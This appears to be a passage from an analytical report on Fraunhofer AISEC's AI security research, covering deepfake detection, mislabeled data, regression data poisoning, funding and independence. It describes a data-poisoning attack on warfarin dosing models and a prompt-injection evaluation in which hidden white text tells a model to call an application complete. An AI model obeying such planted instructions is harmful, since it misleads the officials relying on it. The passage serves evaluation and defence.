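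Attackers can also make a fake harder to detect by playing it over a loudspeaker and recording it again. Müller, Kawa and colleagues tested this in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, six languages and fakes from four generators. The EER of their best detector rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. The detector still recognised about 98% of genuine recordings, but it caught only 59% of one generator's replayed fakes, although it had caught all of that generator's fakes before replay. Adding ordinary noise to the files had little effect, which suggests that replay erases or masks the traces the detector relies on.

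The team then retrained the detector with the acoustic properties of the rooms and devices, and the EER on replayed audio fell to 11.0%. The EER would probably be higher in practice, because the researchers took these properties from the same 109 setups they used in the test, and a real defender doesn't know which room and devices an attacker will use.

The latest experiment in this line changes the training data but not the detector's design. In *Unmasking real-world audio deepfakes* (2025), Combei, Stan and colleagues including Müller collected 196 fake and 192 genuine online videos in eight languages. The fakes include political disinformation and financial scams. Their makers presumably listened to the results and corrected them, whereas researchers generate fakes in bulk. The team called the set AI4T and tried every combination of seven existing datasets as training data. The table gives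 the EER for some of the steps.

| Training data | In-the-Wild | AI4T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASVspoof 2019 only | 3.4% | 27.4% |
| All seven datasets | 2.9% | 29.0% |
| Best three for the two test sets (MLAAD, ODSS, Fake-or-Real) | 3.1% | 13.3% |
| All seven, with 80% of the samples removed | 1.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, with noise and audio compression added | 1.9% | 10.2% |

The first row shows how much detectors have improved since 2022. With the same training data, the lowest error on In-the-Wild was 33.9% then and is 3.4% now, because detectors now use a large speech model pretrained on huge amounts of unlabelled audio. The AI4T column shows that this progress does not carry over to newer fakes. Training on all seven datasets gave slightly worse results there than training on one, while training on three well-chosen datasets halved the error.

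I would not take the 10.2% as a forecast for a new product, though.

The researchers chose the datasets and the share of samples to remove based on results from the same two test sets, so the error would probably be higher on a new collection of fakes.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, gathered 17 public datasets and found that many were large but had little variety. *AUDETER* (2025) contains nearly 3 million fake clips from 21 recent generators. It reports that training on them improves detection considerably, but that very diverse fakes can make a detector worse under the usual training methods. UMBC's *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud* summarises a study of audio from fraudulent advertisements, in which detection improved significantly when the training data included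 real incidents. A bank's recordings of past fraud attempts are therefore especially useful for testing.

AISEC's deepfake page is titled "AI systems reliably expose manipulated audio and video", but its researchers' papers don't support "reliably" for replayed audio or for new fakes from social media.

### Wrong labels and poisoned data

AISEC also offers to check training data, and the department has published a tool for finding wrong labels. Müller and Markert (2019) describe it in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*. The tool trains a classifier on the client's data and then uses it to classify the same data again. It ranks the examples by the probability that the classifier gives to the existing label, lowest first, and a human expert reviews the top of the list. A classifier that memorised the examples would repeat the wrong labels, so the researchers stop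 training early and randomly switch off parts of the network while it learns.

To test the tool, the researchers changed 3% of the labels in 29 datasets. When they reviewed the top 1% of the tool's list, an average of more than 84% of the suggestions were wrong labels. The figure was 98% for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photos. An expert reviewing 500 of those photos would find about 490 of the 1,500 errors, and a review of that size can find a third of them at most. The tool also found errors already present in CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, two widely used image collections.

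Some of the results behind this average were poor. On data about credit card defaults, only 18% of the suggestions were right. On CIFAR-100, the figure fell from 94% to 43% when the researchers swapped labels only between similar classes. Human annotators tend to make that kind of mistake, so a client's result is likely to be closer to the lower figure where classes look alike.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger studied the poisoning of training data for regression models, which predict a number instead of a category. Their example is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause bleeding if the dose is too high and can allow clots if it is too low. The real dataset has 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the data on average. The researchers asked what one malicious contributor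 could do with about that share.

The attacker doesn't know the model or the full dataset and has only a smaller set of similar records. The attack, called Flip, selects the records whose dose is closest to either end of the plausible range. It moves each dose to the opposite end and leaves the patient's details unchanged, so no single value looks impossible. When 2% of the training records were altered this way, the median error across seven models rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the share of patients with an acceptable dose (within 20% of the correct one) fell by 21%. Huber regression, the one model of the seven designed to limit the influence of extreme values, was almost unaffected, with its error rising from 8.40 to 8.46.

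The team also improved a defence called Trim, which repeatedly fits a model and keeps the records that match it best. Trim requires an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and its inventors had tested it with the true share, which a real defender wouldn't know. If the estimate is too low, some poisoned records remain, and if it is too high, Trim discards good records, which in a medical dataset could be those of unusual patients. The new version, iTrim, estimates this share itself. The researchers tested it on 26 datasets and conclude that it works against the attacks they considered. As with the image defences, a client should also ask for a test with attacks adapted to iTrim.

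### Errors in the pipeline

The speech experiments also suggest a way to review a training pipeline. A reviewer can compare simple properties of the two classes, such as length, silence, loudness and file format, and train a tiny model on those alone. If it does well, the main model may be relying on the same properties. Developers can prevent some of these problems during training. For the MLAAD experiments, the researchers re-encoded a random 20% of the clips in formats such as MP3 to keep the model from using the format to identify fakes.

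Preprocessing can also throw away useful information. Many detectors in the literature cut every recording to four seconds. In the 2022 comparison, Müller and colleagues used the full recordings instead, which required little more than computing time, and the average EER on ASVspoof fell from 18.9% to 9.9%.

A detector's equal error rate (EER) can overstate its accuracy in use. Testers need to know which recordings are fake to find the threshold for the EER, but a company that installs the detector has to fix a threshold in advance. In the replay study, one detector had an EER of 12.5% on the original files, which would mean 87.5% correct answers at the ideal threshold. At the standard threshold of 50%, it got only 67.6% right.

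## Who pays for the work and how this shapes the research

Fraunhofer institutes fund their research from three sources. The German federal and state governments provide base funding, which an institute can largely spend as it chooses. Researchers usually apply for public project money with a proposal on a subject the funder has chosen. Companies pay for research on their own questions and often keep the results confidential.

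According to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, base funding may cover at most a third of what it calls contract research. The term includes projects that ministries pay for as well as orders from companies. Contract research came to €3,152 million in 2025.

| Source | € million | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts with industry | 768 | 24% |
| Licence fees from industry | 198 | 6% |
| Projects for German federal ministries | 755 | 24% |
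| Projects for German states | 186 | 6% |
| EU projects | 157 | 5% |
| Foundations, universities and others | 156 | 5% |
| Remainder, mostly base funding | 932 | 30% |

Fraunhofer combines the first two rows and reports record industry revenue of €966 million, 11% more than in 2024. About a fifth of this is licence income from existing inventions rather than payment for commissioned work. Another 2.6% comes from customers in public administration and defence. Vehicle manufacturers account for 4.6% and banks and insurers for 3.6%, spread over 75 institutes. Project money from federal ministries fell by 11% in the same year.

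The mix differs a lot between institutes. Fraunhofer IIS's *Facts and figures* puts industry's share of that institute's 2025 expenses, excluding investments, at 58%.

### AISEC's budget

AISEC is a small part of this. Its research volume was €14.12 million in 2021 and €20.63 million in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023*. The volume was €20.77 million in 2024, according to *Unsere Mission*, a summary of the institute's mission and finances. These totals cover all seven departments.

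AISEC attributed 9% of its 2023 industry revenue to "AI and security", which would mean that companies spend roughly €0.6 million to €1.1 million a year on AI work there. The lower figure assumes that industry supplied 31% of the institute's income, the Fraunhofer average in 2025, and the higher one assumes that industry's share was as large as at Fraunhofer IIS. Fraunhofer's operating costs are roughly €100,000 per employee, so this money would pay for about six to eleven people. The category may also include AI that protects other systems, so the share for testing models is probably smaller.

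### Paying customers

Fraunhofer AISEC's 2024 report includes interviews with two customers, Governikus and SICK, neither of which came to the institute for an AI test. Governikus, which develops the German government's app for online identification, wanted help making the app easy to use and encrypting messages between groups of people. SICK uses QuBA, a questionnaire of 30 to 40 questions for estimating the risk of a simple product in one or two hours. The table of contents of AISEC's 2025 report lists a testimonial by Daniel Meister of Airbus Defence and Space but doesn't name its subject, so the listing is not evidence of an AI contract.

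In an interview in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Jahresbericht 2022*, Dirk Kretzschmar, managing director of the testing company TÜViT, says his company needs new test methods but isn't set up to do the research. It therefore works with AISEC, including on a framework for testing AI. Kretzschmar also calls for compulsory testing of AI in sensitive areas. TÜViT sells tests, so it would profit from such a rule.

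The named examples of work on a customer's own AI are the 2023 dataset projects for Bundesdruckerei and Logsight. The insurer whose voice login the researchers defeated was presumably also a client, since a penetration test needs the owner's permission, but AISEC doesn't name it. None of these customers is a carmaker or camera manufacturer. A buyer from either industry should ask for a reference, though earlier clients may have to agree first.

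### Commissions from the government

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, pays for this work for a different reason than companies do. It wants to know how a whole class of systems can fail, and it can use the findings to advise others.

The BSI commissioned *Security of AI-Systems: Fundamentals. Adversarial Deep Learning*, a study directly on CST's subject that is listed in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Publications*. AISEC wrote it with Fraunhofer IAIS, TÜViT and the company Neurocat. It gives an overview of the weaknesses of machine learning and of good practice in protecting it. TÜViT was a partner in this study, although AISEC presents TÜViT as a customer elsewhere.

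Fraunhofer AISEC won a second commission, on quantum machine learning, together with the consultancy d-fine and AQT, an Austrian maker of quantum computers. A typical quantum machine learning model encodes the input in the states of quantum bits, applies a series of adjustable operations and measures the result. Training adjusts those operations until the measurements match the correct labels.

Some security problems of quantum models, such as adversarial examples and data poisoning, also affect ordinary models. Others are new, and testers have to find out, for example, whether the random errors in today's quantum computers hamper an attacker or only make the model less accurate. The department's publications include a 2024 comparison of how well quantum and classical models withstand attacks. The subject is not yet relevant to most companies, because their products contain no quantum models.

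### The AIgenCY grant

Fraunhofer AISEC leads AIgenCY, a research project on generative AI in cybersecurity. According to AISEC's *Generative AI in cyberspace*, the federal research ministry funds the project with five million euros over three years. CISPA, the Technical University of Berlin and the Free University of Berlin also take part, and the Heidelberg AI company Aleph Alpha cooperates with them. Because the ministry pays for the work, none of these partners is AISEC's client.

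The five million euros are for the whole project. If AISEC receives a third, this one grant provides about €0.56 million a year, nearly as much as the lower estimate above for all of its AI work for companies.

Much of AIgenCY studies how attackers could use generative AI to write malware, gather information on a target or run fraud campaigns. The researchers also work on watermarks that show where data came from. A company that wants its chatbot tested would benefit mainly from two other parts of the project. The team examines how generative models reach their decisions to find systematic weaknesses, and it is setting up a laboratory to try out attacks and defences in realistic scenarios.

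Some of AISEC's public money for AI goes to work outside CST. The consumer protection ministry supported the Centre for Trustworthy AI, where the think tank iRights.Lab worked with AISEC, Fraunhofer IAIS and the Free University of Berlin. According to Fraunhofer AISEC, its Berlin department led the institute's part, and the department's head, Marian Margraf, wanted technical guarantees that AI systems don't discriminate. That is a worthwhile goal, but a printed pattern can still cause errors in a model that treats everyone equally.

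AISEC has also joined the Coalition for Secure AI, an international initiative under the standards organisation OASIS Open. The coalition's members develop methods and tools for building AI securely. Membership gives the institute a say in shared practices, but it is not a contract or a certificate.

### MÖVE and the scoring of language models

Fraunhofer AISEC calls MÖVE, the model comparison led by Bundesdruckerei, the first "holistic" comparison for the public sector. The institute does not explain on its website how the models are scored or which part of the work is its own. The following account therefore describes general practice.

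Evaluators start with a set of typical tasks, such as summarising a citizen's objection to a parking fine. If a task has one right answer, a program can check it. For free text, people or a second language model grade the answers against a checklist. The second model is cheaper but makes mistakes, such as grading long answers too highly, so careful evaluators check a sample by hand. They also run each task several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

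The security part needs its own tasks. A common one tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Suppose an applicant adds a line in white type to a letter, telling the model to describe the application as complete. The evaluators prepare 200 such letters. If model A follows the hidden line in 30 of them and model B in 4, the attack success rates are 15% and 2%. Evaluators can similarly test whether a model reveals confidential text from its instructions or another citizen's file.

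They also need to count how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless.

A combined score can hide differences in security. If model A gets 90 points for its answers and 50 for security, and model B gets 70 for each, both average 70. An authority that only wants drafts for a clerk to check might reasonably choose A. If the model can change records by itself, B is the better choice, though even its 2% may be too high, because an attacker can send fifty letters. Authorities should therefore look at the separate security score and check which attacks it covers. They also need to test the finished application, since the model's score doesn't reflect which files and functions they connect to it.

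### Do contracts set the agenda?

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft says its funding model keeps research in line with the market's needs. If that is true of CST's research, the department's papers should follow what companies order. Fraunhofer AISEC lists 60 publications by the department from 2014 to 2025. They divide as follows when grouped by title, with each counted once.

| Subject | 2014–15 | 2016–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–25 |
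| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated software testing | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks on models and defences | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Anomaly detection | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Faked or altered speech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Quantum computing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The subjects clearly change, but not as one would expect if they followed company orders. The department's first example of a product it can evaluate is face recognition cameras, yet face recognition appears in none of the 60 titles. Quantum computing is the largest subject of the last three years, although few companies can have much use for it yet.

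This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies often keep the results of their contracts confidential. The department could have tested twenty face recognition cameras without publishing anything about them. The list is therefore a poor guide to how the staff spend their time, and a better one to which research they can publish.

Some of the department's research matches public projects it has joined. A 2017 paper on managing cyber incidents in European infrastructure closely fits ECOSSIAN, a project on detection and warning systems for critical infrastructure. The papers on quantum computing fit BayQS, a Bavarian competence centre, and also the BSI commission. AISEC doesn't say when that commission began, so it isn't clear whether the BSI's money led to the papers or the papers helped to win the commission. I think the second is at least as likely, since an authority would be unlikely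 to hire a team with no record in the subject.

AIgenCY is harder to find. No title on the list mentions language models, even though AISEC announced the project in 2024. Timing may be the reason, as the list has only four papers from 2025 and none from 2026. Franziska Boenisch co-wrote one of the four, on training with private data. Her previous employer, CISPA, is a partner in AIgenCY, so the paper may be connected to it.

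The papers' subjects match their authors much more closely than the projects. Konstantin Böttinger is an author of all six papers on automated software testing, Nicolas Müller of all nine on faked or altered speech, and Pascal Debus of all seven on quantum computing. This suggests that the department's subjects depend heavily on who works there, although any research group has specialists, however it is funded, and they can stay only if somebody pays their salaries. Staff interests may explain which subjects the department proposes, but funders decide which ones continue.

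If staff interests matter as much as the list suggests, Boenisch's appointment as director should lead to more papers on privacy, her subject, even without a new grant for them.

The research field also has trends. Many groups took up adversarial examples in the late 2010s, and the department's papers on attacks increased at about the same time. Its first paper on audio deepfakes appeared at a workshop of the ASVspoof challenge, whose organisers supply a dataset and invite everyone to work on it. Some of the department's other work was early, including two papers from 2015 on tampering with training data, when most companies did not yet have models to protect.

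The list offers little evidence that company contracts set the research agenda. Public programmes probably have more influence, and the interests of a few researchers more still. The department has the most experience in areas where one of its specialists has worked for years, so a client may want to ask who would carry out the test.

Researchers also influence their funders. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Newsletter 2 2025* (2025), the institute was lead author of a paper on generative AI for the scientific working group of the National Cyber Security Council. The president of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft sits on the Chancellor's strategy group for technology and innovation. When a ministry later funds research on secure generative AI, it may be following advice from the people who apply for the money. This is hard to avoid because they know the subject best, but it means a public funding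 call isn't a fully independent sign of what is needed.

### Relevance, secrecy and independence

The main advantage of contract work is access to real systems. Researchers can download a public dataset of voices, but they need an insurer's consent to legally attack its phone line. A real product also has cheap microphones, old software and impatient customers, which laboratory experiments tend to leave out. Thomas Caspers of the BSI gives a similar reason for working with AISEC on chip security. He told the institute in an interview that he values results the BSI can use directly in its technical work.

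This access requires secrecy. AISEC's TISAX certificate, for example, covers the protection of prototype vehicles and pictures of them. A carmaker probably wouldn't lend out a prototype without that protection. But when results stay with the client, other researchers can't check the method, and other companies with the same weakness don't learn of it.

Researchers can publish a method without naming the client, and some contract work does become public. SICK, for instance, is considering releasing QuBA under an open-source licence. But published accounts can be incomplete. Other insurers can learn about the risk from the account of the insurer's voice login, but it omits the success rate. Published accounts may also over-represent successful break-ins, because these make better stories than failed attempts.

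Critics of contract research also worry that an institute that has to earn most of its budget may prefer projects that bring in money this year over ones that might matter in ten years. Fraunhofer does face financial pressure. In 2025 the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft took €60 million from its reserve of licence income to balance the budget and cover additional needs at its institutes. It also introduced an indicator of each institute's viability, which includes its immediate finances and mix of income, but also its capacity to innovate.

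Base funding is meant to counter this, and CST's work on deepfakes suggests that long projects are possible. Müller and colleagues have worked on the subject since 2021, longer than a three-year grant would last, and were still extending the MLAAD dataset in September 2026. ATHENE, a cybersecurity research centre run by two other Fraunhofer institutes with three universities, is funded differently, with long-term money from the German research ministry and the state of Hesse. Its €26 million for 2025 exceeds AISEC's entire research volume for 2024.

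The most serious objection to client-funded testing is that the tester may not be independent. A company that pays for a test usually hopes to pass, and a tester who wants more work from that company has a reason not to disappoint it. Commercial testing companies have the same problem, but AISEC is better placed than most of them because it belongs to a nonprofit organisation with base funding and doesn't depend on income from certificates. A client that orders a test for its own use also has little to gain from a flattering result. The conflict of interest is greater when the client wants to show the report to customers or authorities.

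AISEC has close ties to Bundesdruckerei, which paid for work on its own datasets and leads MÖVE. AISEC's 2024 report lists Bundesdruckerei's chief executive, Stefan Hofschen, as spokesperson of the institute's advisory board. A second Bundesdruckerei manager sits on the board, as do people from Siemens, Infineon, the research ministry and the Bavarian economics ministry. AISEC publishes these names, and the board has twelve members, so no single organisation dominates it. Nothing suggests that Bundesdruckerei has influenced a result, but if AISEC tested a Bundesdruckerei product for a buyer, the buyer would have good reason to ask for a second tester.

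For other clients, a few contract terms can reduce the problem. The two sides can agree on the attacks and the measure of success before the test starts, so that neither can later drop an attack with embarrassing results. They can also agree that the client may show the report to outsiders only in full. The client can allow the researchers to publish the method and anonymised results once it has had time to fix the weaknesses.
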